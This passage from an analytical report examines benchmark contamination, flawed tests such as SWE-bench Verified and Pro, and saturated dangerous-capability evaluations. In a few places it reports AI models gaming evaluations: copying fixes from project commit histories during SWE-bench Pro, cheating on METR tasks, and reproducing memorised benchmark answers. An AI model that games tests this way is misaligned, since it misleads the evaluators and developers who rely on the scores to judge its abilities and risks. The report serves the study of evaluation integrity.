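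These checks are unusually thorough, but none is precise. The first shows that the old and new problems look alike, though they could still differ in difficulty. The 14 solvers' scores varied by about one problem each, so their averages could not reveal a small difference. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B could solve few problems of either kind, so a floor effect may have hidden a difference. The Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which suggests GSM1k may be a little easier. If so, the drops in other models' scores would understate how inflated their GSM8K scores were.

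The largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues concluded that some models had partly memorised GSM8K but could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

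The strongest models may have had contaminated training data even though their scores did not drop on the new questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspected instead that a strong model solves the new problems even if its training data was contaminated. The earlier formula for leaks implies that such a model has little to gain from memorised answers. By June 2024, the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K, so a remake could no longer reveal much about them.

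### Splitting questions by date

Contest problems have public release dates, so evaluators can compare scores on old and new problems without writing any themselves. In 2024, Jain and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared. They found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from about September 2023 onwards, close to the model's release, whereas the scores of GPT models were more stable.

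In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues extended the idea to software repair with SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new tasks from public code repositories. They compared models' scores on it with those on SWE-bench Verified, and suggested that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on the older test. But people had screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clarity, while software selected the SWE-rebench tasks, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty as well as age.

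The MathArena project (Balunović et al., 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models did better on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, which Balunović and colleagues regard as a sign of contamination.

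Contests have few problems, though. AIME has 30 a year, so the standard error of a 70% score is about 8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two years is about 12. Running a model many times on each problem reduces the random variation from its answers, but not from the choice of problems. Testing more models doesn't remove the variation from the choice of problems either, because they all face the same 30.

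A model's cutoff date also doesn't cleanly separate the questions it has seen from those it hasn't. People go on copying and discussing a contest problem for years, so a problem published just before the cutoff may have few copies in the training data. Post-training can add newer material, and contest organizers may unknowingly reuse an old problem. All of this makes contamination harder to detect by comparing scores on old and new questions.

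Evaluators can allow for changes in difficulty by comparing two models with different training cutoffs. If one model's training data ends in January and the other's in July, problems from the spring could be in only the newer model's data, and problems from the autumn could be in neither's. If the newer model leads by 16 points on the spring problems but by 10 on the autumn ones, the extra 6 points suggest that it had seen some of the spring problems. Harder autumn problems would have lowered both models' scores, so most of their effect cancels. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

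### Whether inflation grows with exposure

If contamination raises scores, models should do best on the questions with the most copies online. Bordt and colleagues planted copies of test questions in training data in a controlled experiment and found that accuracy rose with the number of copies. For models already in use, evaluators have to rely on correlations between accuracy and the number of copies online.

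In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured how often problems from the websites Codeforces and Project Euler appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT models were more likely to solve the problems that appeared more often, but only among problems published before the models' training cutoff. Easy problems may attract more attention, which could explain the link, but the link should then continue after the cutoff, so its absence there is good evidence of contamination. However, a link would be harder to detect among newer problems because they have had less time to spread and models solve fewer of them.

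Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison across models instead of problems. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to show a larger drop in score on GSM1k, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorising the test problems would explain this, but so might heavy training on similar problems, which makes all text of that kind more probable. Comparing the probabilities each model assigned to old and new problems would help separate the two explanations.

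In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. A model may therefore do better on a familiar kind of problem even if that particular problem never appeared in its training data. Of the three studies, only the one by Roberts and colleagues helps to rule this out, because it includes a comparison with problems published after the cutoff.

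### Altered coding tasks

The newest evidence comes from MaxxBench, a set of deliberately changed tasks that Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026. It is based on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in real software projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and provides new reference solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames.

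Lo and Lo reported that small changes like this sharply reduced many agents' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two models, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Result | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

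Each drop is more than three times its standard error if the attempts are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. But the altered tasks may be harder, and the comparison includes no human scores and no model known to be uncontaminated.

Each model's drop is the sum of the added difficulty and the inflation in its original score. If the added difficulty lowered both scores by the same amount, subtracting DeepSeek's 13.3-point drop from Kimi's 15.8-point drop leaves 2.5 points, which is how much more Kimi's original score was inflated than DeepSeek's. Kimi's total inflation would be 2.5 points if the changes made the tasks 13.3 points harder, because DeepSeek's score would then not have been inflated, but nobody has shown that it wasn't. If the changes added no difficulty, DeepSeek's score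 was inflated by 13.3 points and Kimi's by 15.8.

The 2.5-point figure also assumes that the added difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Other assumptions are just as reasonable. The altered tasks might add a requirement that every model meets with the same probability, or the added difficulty might cut every model's odds of success by the same proportion, as in item response theory. The table shows Kimi's predicted score on the altered tasks under each assumption, based on DeepSeek's drop.

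| Effect of the added difficulty | Predicted score for Kimi | Actual score | Unexplained drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same loss in points | 70.5% | 68.0% | 2.5 |
| Same share of successes lost | 69.1% | 68.0% | 1.1 |
| Same proportional fall in odds | 73.4% | 68.0% | 5.4 |

None of these gaps is clearly larger than chance could produce. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the 2.5-point difference is about 6 points. Repeated attempts at one task are related, so the true error may be larger or smaller, and calculating it would require task-by-task results. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that Kimi's DeepSWE score is more inflated than DeepSeek's. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included hidden Terminal-Bench rules, which is much better evidence against it, although it concerns a different benchmark.

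Even an unexplained drop that is clearly larger than chance could have a cause other than leaked tasks. The model may have been trained on many similar tasks, or it may name files in the usual way and miss an unusual instruction. A customer would want to know about either weakness.

Models also make occasional mistakes on variants of questions they can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on elementary questions in groups of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single prompts, but on average they got all four prompts in a group right only 85.8% of the time. Occasional slips would explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent prompts right only 89% of the time.

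Evaluators should compare a model's average score on all the original questions with its average score on all the altered ones. If they instead test a model only on variants of the questions it happened to get right, almost any imperfect model will seem to have memorised the originals.

### Measuring the difference in difficulty

The most direct remedy is to test a reference model that finished training before the benchmark came out, so it cannot have seen the original questions. DeepSWE dates from 2026, so an open-weight model from 2025 would do. If that model fell from 72% on the original tasks to 60% on the altered ones, about 12 points of the other models' drops would probably be due to the altered tasks being harder. That would leave about 1 point of inflation for DeepSeek and 4 for Kimi. If it fell only from 72% to 71%, something other than difficulty would have to explain nearly all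 of both drops.

The reference model should score about as well as the models under suspicion. Otherwise the result again depends on how difficulty affects models of different ability. A very weak model would be useless because it would fail most tasks in both versions. If no clean model is good enough, evaluators can use the average of many models, as Xiao and Cheng did. But if a leak affects all of those models, the new questions will seem harder than they are.

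People can also serve as the reference, because they have not memorised the benchmark. Evaluators should give each person only one version of a task, chosen at random, since anyone who has just solved the original will find the altered version easier. If engineers complete 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the altered ones, the changes have made the tasks harder. This is expensive when each task takes hours, and what is difficult for a model is not always difficult for a person. An engineer might easily follow a rule requiring lowercase filenames, while a model might stop following it halfway through a long task. The model's score would then drop on the altered tasks even if it had not memorised the originals.

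Matching old and new questions by rated difficulty takes less work. According to Epoch AI, the people who reviewed SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour, leaving 9% at more than an hour. The table compares that mix with a hypothetical newer test that has more long tasks, assuming the model does equally well on old and new tasks of the same length.

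| Estimated time | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Share of newer test | Model's accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 20% | 90% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 52% | 50% | 75% |
| Over an hour | 9% | 30% | 40% |

The model would score 77.7% on the old test and 67.5% on the new one, a drop of about 10 points, even if it had memorised none of the old questions. If evaluators weight the new results by the old test's mix of task lengths, the drop disappears.

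Matching old and new questions by a difficulty rating removes only the differences that the rating captures. Zhang and colleagues matched problems by the number of steps needed to solve them, but warned that this is a rough guide to difficulty. Recht and colleagues repeated the original data-collection procedure as closely as they could and still ended up with harder images. Evaluators who match questions should therefore test a reference model that was not trained on either set, to check that the matching worked.

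## Two cases: SWE-bench Verified and tests of dangerous capabilities

Faulty items in a benchmark lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so when a benchmark has both, a plausible total can hide two large errors. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of how well AI models repair software. Developers have also used it to judge whether their models are becoming dangerous. Many of the other tests they use for that purpose have reached their ceilings.

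### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A user of such a project reports a problem as an "issue". A programmer then fixes it in a "pull request", which contains the new code and tests for it. SWE-bench asks a model to repeat the repair:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
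2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. Software runs the tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the model broke nothing else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The programmer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported issue is that the software ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, the model's code must display a warning in the exact words that the programmers settled on in a later discussion that the model can't see.

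OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove such tasks. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI took the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o, which had scored 16% on the original test, scored 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as they should if the developers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

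In the same post, OpenAI warned that models trained on web text had probably already seen the tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in half a year. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, three models from two companies score between 80.0% and 80.9%. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 81.4% by telling it to use its tools more and test its work. That 0.6-point gain is larger than the 0.1-point gap between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor.

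OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, and published the results in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any person or model:

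- About 49 tasks had tests that demand one particular way of writing the code. In a task from the project pylint, the tests call a function by the name "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the issue.
- About 26 had tests for features that the issue does not mention. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue describes one bug, but the tests cover three bugs that the programmer had fixed together.
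- About seven had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. A reader who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think that the best models still failed about a fifth of ordinary programming tasks.

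OpenAI selected tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the audit could find tests that reject correct solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect ones.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, and a plan to include it.

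OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to elicit details of it from each model. A language model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second check confirmed that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short extract of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of an issue and its fix from the task's ID alone.

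These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the fixes, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate, so we can't tell how many. The models could have learned the fixes from GitHub without seeing the benchmark's own files. The issues and fixes were there before SWE-bench existed, and even the identification code consists of the project's name and the pull request number. In the scheme of Angulo and colleagues, training on the GitHub originals is exposure to the source document, and removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have prevented it.

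### A false ceiling with a leak above it

A good programmer can pass a fair test without having seen the fix, but success on a flawed task depends mainly on knowing or guessing a hidden detail. In the earlier formula for leaks, the true accuracy p on flawed tasks is close to zero, so the observed score is roughly q, the chance of answering from memory. Exposure to the fixes therefore raises scores far more on flawed tasks than on the others.

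GPT-5.2's published score of 80.0% gives a rough idea of the combined effect. The table assumes that the 31 nearly impossible tasks GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 flawed ones, and that it solved all 31 in the run that produced the published score.

| Tasks | Number | Solved by GPT-5.2 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a known flaw | 418 | 369 | 88% |
| Flawed | 82 | 31 | 38% |
| All | 500 | 400 | 80% |

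On these assumptions, GPT-5.2 solved 88% of the sound tasks, so it was better at programming than its score suggested. But an equally capable model that had not learned any of the hidden details would have scored only 74%. That is six points below GPT-5.2's actual score, a gap as large as the rise in the record score over the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same.

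Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Overview*, a page in an unofficial online summary of the model's system card. That is ten points above the supposed ceiling. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have solved more than 60% of the flawed ones.

Memory is one explanation. Another is that a stronger model can guess what a project's programmers would have done. OpenAI acknowledged that a model might happen to create the function that the pylint tests require. Some of the 82 tasks may also have been fairer than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

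Anthropic tested the first explanation by leaving out tasks that showed signs of memorisation. The model's gains remained however strict the cut-off was, according to *Section 6* of the same summary. Easily detectable recall is therefore unlikely to explain the 13-point lead over Opus 4.6. The test is weaker evidence about the absolute score, because detection methods miss a good deal of what models have learnt. Anthropic could not resolve the same doubts about MMMU-Pro, a test with images, and left out the result.

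### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But the tasks and tests in SWE-bench Pro also come from the history of existing software projects, so the tests could have the same faults.

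In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running its code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task.

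| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Highest score if nobody can pass a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | 56 | 105 |

The last two rows, calculated from OpenAI's figures, show that some broken tasks can be passed. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The agents' review put about 30 tasks in this group, and the engineers put about 69. Both numbers are too small to account for all the passes on broken tasks, so the best model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. It may have guessed well or had information about the fix.

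Some models did get such information during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

Errors in SWE-bench Pro lower some scores and raise others, so evaluators cannot correct a published score by dividing it by the ceiling. They would have to remove the broken tasks and recalculate every model's score.

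OpenAI conducted both audits, and it competes with the other companies whose models these benchmarks rank. When it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its GPT-5.2 was slightly behind two of Anthropic's models. The examples it published support the general finding, and they are easy to check because the code and tests are public. The percentages depend more on judgement, because the reviewers had to decide what a competent programmer could reasonably infer from a vague request. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks. But OpenAI withdrew a benchmark it had recommended five months earlier, which makes a purely self-interested motive less likely.

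### When a faulty test makes a model look safe

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly for safety. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, it used the benchmark to help judge whether models could act autonomously. A test that rejects correct solutions is a particular problem for this use because it makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

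Anthropic used 45 of the benchmark's hardest tasks in a similar way. Its policy has a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it set the pass mark at half of the 45 tasks, or 22.5. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, below the mark. But if three of the tasks had tests that rejected the model's correct solutions, it solved more than half of the other 42. Wrongly placing the model below the mark would have had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already met the security requirements that the checkpoint triggers, but with a different threshold the same error could have changed a decision about safeguards.

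### Failing an easy test and passing one

Developers often test for a dangerous ability with a set of easier tasks that any model with that ability should be able to do. Anthropic's example is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which could make AI development too fast for safety measures to keep up. Failing most of a set of short research exercises rules out this ability, but a model that passes them may still be unable to plan a week of work.

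Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 99% of the time. How much evaluators learn from the result then depends on how often models without the ability pass.

| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
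| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

In the first row, a fail almost rules out the danger, while a pass is a reason to investigate. In the second row, ordinary progress has made the test easy for nearly every new model, so a pass leaves the estimate almost unchanged, at 10%. A model that passes may well be harmless, but the test can no longer be used to show that.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the evaluators gave it a fair chance to succeed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of code. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup when run with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so the standard setup alone would have suggested that the model could not reach that level.

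### Anthropic's saturated tests

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. These tests no longer helped to rule out dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic planned to drop them. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Threshold | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 4 times | Yes |
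| Scaled-down research projects (score from 0 to 1) | 0.612 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language, complex cases | 65.8% | 90% | No |

The compiler result shows that the model still had limits, but Anthropic did not regard the remaining tests as enough for a decision.

The cybersecurity tests had reached the same point. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the challenges in Cybench, and Anthropic wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. The Cybench figure is pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 15% of attempts at each challenge would still score about 99%. This scoring is sensible for safety, because an attacker can also try repeatedly, but it makes scores reach the ceiling sooner. The success rate on single attempts might still have distinguished two models that both scored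 100%.

On some biology tests, models had more room to improve. In one trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. *Claude Mythos Preview*, the unofficial summary's main page, gives an average of 4.3 for that later model, which is below the old threshold but well above the new one. The change may be justified, since a protocol with four critical errors is unlikely to work, but it also makes the verdict depend heavily on where experts set the threshold.

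### A staff survey in place of tests

Anthropic's research tests were saturated, so it based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. It concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it.

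METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance of full automation would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. The survey's title and wording also suggested which answer was expected. Anthropic had followed up only with the five staff members whose answers implied danger, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

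METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to ask about. Research could speed up dangerously without being fully automated if AI systems did all the programming and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own measurements and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from use is available only after release, so it cannot help a company decide whether to release a model. METR's review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

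### METR's longest tasks

METR's own measurements have a ceiling too. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer.

The suite has so few long tasks that small changes in scoring greatly change the results. METR's estimate for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Adding more short tasks would not resolve this difference, because it comes from the long tasks.

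### Trends, comparisons and harder tests

For later models, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a striking leap in scores on many benchmarks. It also reports that the model saturated all the task-based tests of automated research, and that 1 of 18 surveyed staff thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic also used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, to check whether its models were improving faster than before. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, which Anthropic attributed to human research rather than to AI. A trend can give a warning even when no single test has a meaningful pass mark. But the range is wide, so the measurement is uncertain, and the index cannot show what caused the acceleration.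 It also needs a steady supply of benchmarks that the newest models have not saturated.

A comparison with an earlier model requires less. In the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not exceed the abilities of Mythos Preview and that the risks therefore remained low. This inference is reasonable if the earlier judgement was right and the safeguards are at least as good. It does not apply to a model that is stronger than all its predecessors, which is the case that matters most.

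Anthropic has also replaced some saturated tests. For Claude Opus 5, it reported five cybersecurity evaluations, including the newly added CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, along with outside tests on simulated computer networks.

Epoch AI describes a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar. They also looked similar because some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap in the models' ability to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

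### A laboratory trial near the floor

Leading models now do better than many experts on written biology tests. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. These scores don't measure whether a model helps an untrained person in a laboratory. The largest public trial of that question had a floor effect, the opposite problem from the saturated tests.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with certain safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed all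 three core tasks.

| Completed all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The groups differed by one success, but this does not show that the models were useless, because the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Doubling the odds of success would have meant nine or ten successes in the group with language models instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting about a tripling, but the trial lost much of its power because so few people succeeded in either group.

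The results were more informative on an easier task, cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). This second comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups, and because the researchers tested several tasks, which makes a chance result more likely.

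Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Counting steps avoids the floor much as bits per byte does for a small base model. The 21 results are not independent evidence, though, because the same people took the steps and had to complete earlier ones to reach later ones. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

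The trial therefore gives some evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one. It also shows that most novices with these models could not complete the work in eight weeks, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. This low success rate is reassuring because the real task is harder. But the result applies to the models of mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

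The participants' experience may explain why high scores on written tests did not lead to success in practical tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because videos show techniques that are hard to describe. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice would struggle to notice. For future trials, Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to estimate how many people will succeed without AI, or more time for participants to finish.

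## Ways to keep a test hard and unseen

The owner of a test decides who may see the items, how long they stay in use and how hard they are. These choices affect how soon the answers leak and how soon the best models reach the ceiling. Researchers have proposed many protective designs but rarely measured how well they work, so much of the evidence comes from cases where a design failed.

### Private sets

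The ARC Prize Foundation divides its ARC-AGI tasks into three tiers. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses semi-private tasks to test companies' models over the internet, and each company must agree not to keep the data. It reserves fully private tasks for its competition and gives only a few trusted partners access to them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 of each and only 25 public tasks.

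*Position* (2025) calls AI competitions the gold standard of rigour because contestants face tasks unlike any they trained on. But evaluators who test a closed model have to send its developer the questions.

That makes the no-retention agreement essential, but insisting on it can leave a model without a verified score. In June 2026, Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, so one of the strongest models had no verified score at its release.

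The agreement can also change what a test measures. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Johan Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones. Land attributes part of the gap to OpenAI's no-retention mode, which stops the model from calling tools. The gap could also be due to chance, since the standard error of a 73% score on 120 tasks is about 4 points.

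Researchers without access to the private tasks have to use the public ones. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports results on the 400 public tasks for this reason, and warns that these results may overstate how well the systems would do on unseen tasks.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing models' scores on its public and semi-private tasks. According to its testing policy, a shrinking gap can mean the semi-private tasks have become exposed. But the gap also shrinks as models approach the ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher.

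The comparison also requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation's documents are inconsistent about this for ARC-AGI-3. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public set as materially easier than the private one. Its testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one, and says the foundation accepts outside submissions if their public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. If the two sets were equally hard, a submission would still be accepted after a leak added 10 points to its semi-private score.

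Repeated testing leaks information even if nobody copies a question. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, whose scores vary by about 2 points by chance, and releases the highest-scoring one. That version's score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. The foundation therefore tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

### Training on lookalikes

Keeping tasks private did not stop developers from preparing for ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do so. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Millions of these puzzles cover the range of possible tasks so densely that a private puzzle is no longer unfamiliar to the model.

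The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but it correctly translated the numbers into ARC-AGI's colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on millions of lookalikes, because the public tasks use the same colours.

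For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private tasks different from the public ones. It also checked that tasks differed from each other by asking whether one program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions are 100 and 120 lines long, a joint program of 110 lines or fewer suggests the two tasks are too similar.

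It is too early to say whether this worked. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 steeply in July 2026, but The Decoder reported narrower gains on independent tests and considered it plausible that targeted training explained part of the jump. Anthropic has not said what caused it. There is also no good evidence that keeping a test private delays saturation in general, since the survey of 60 benchmarks included only four private ones.

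### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The independence of a private test depends on who can read it. OpenAI's o3 model set a record on FrontierMath soon after Epoch AI announced the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test. OpenAI owned them and had the solutions, except for a set of 50 then in preparation, for which it would receive the problems but not the solutions.

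Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a forum post cited by The Decoder.

In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. Outsiders cannot check such a promise. It also doesn't stop a developer who can read the problems from collecting training data on the same areas of mathematics, or from releasing whichever version of a model solves the most problems.

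The withheld solutions allow a partial check. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. The table compares GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 result, described earlier, with two others.

| Model and test | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
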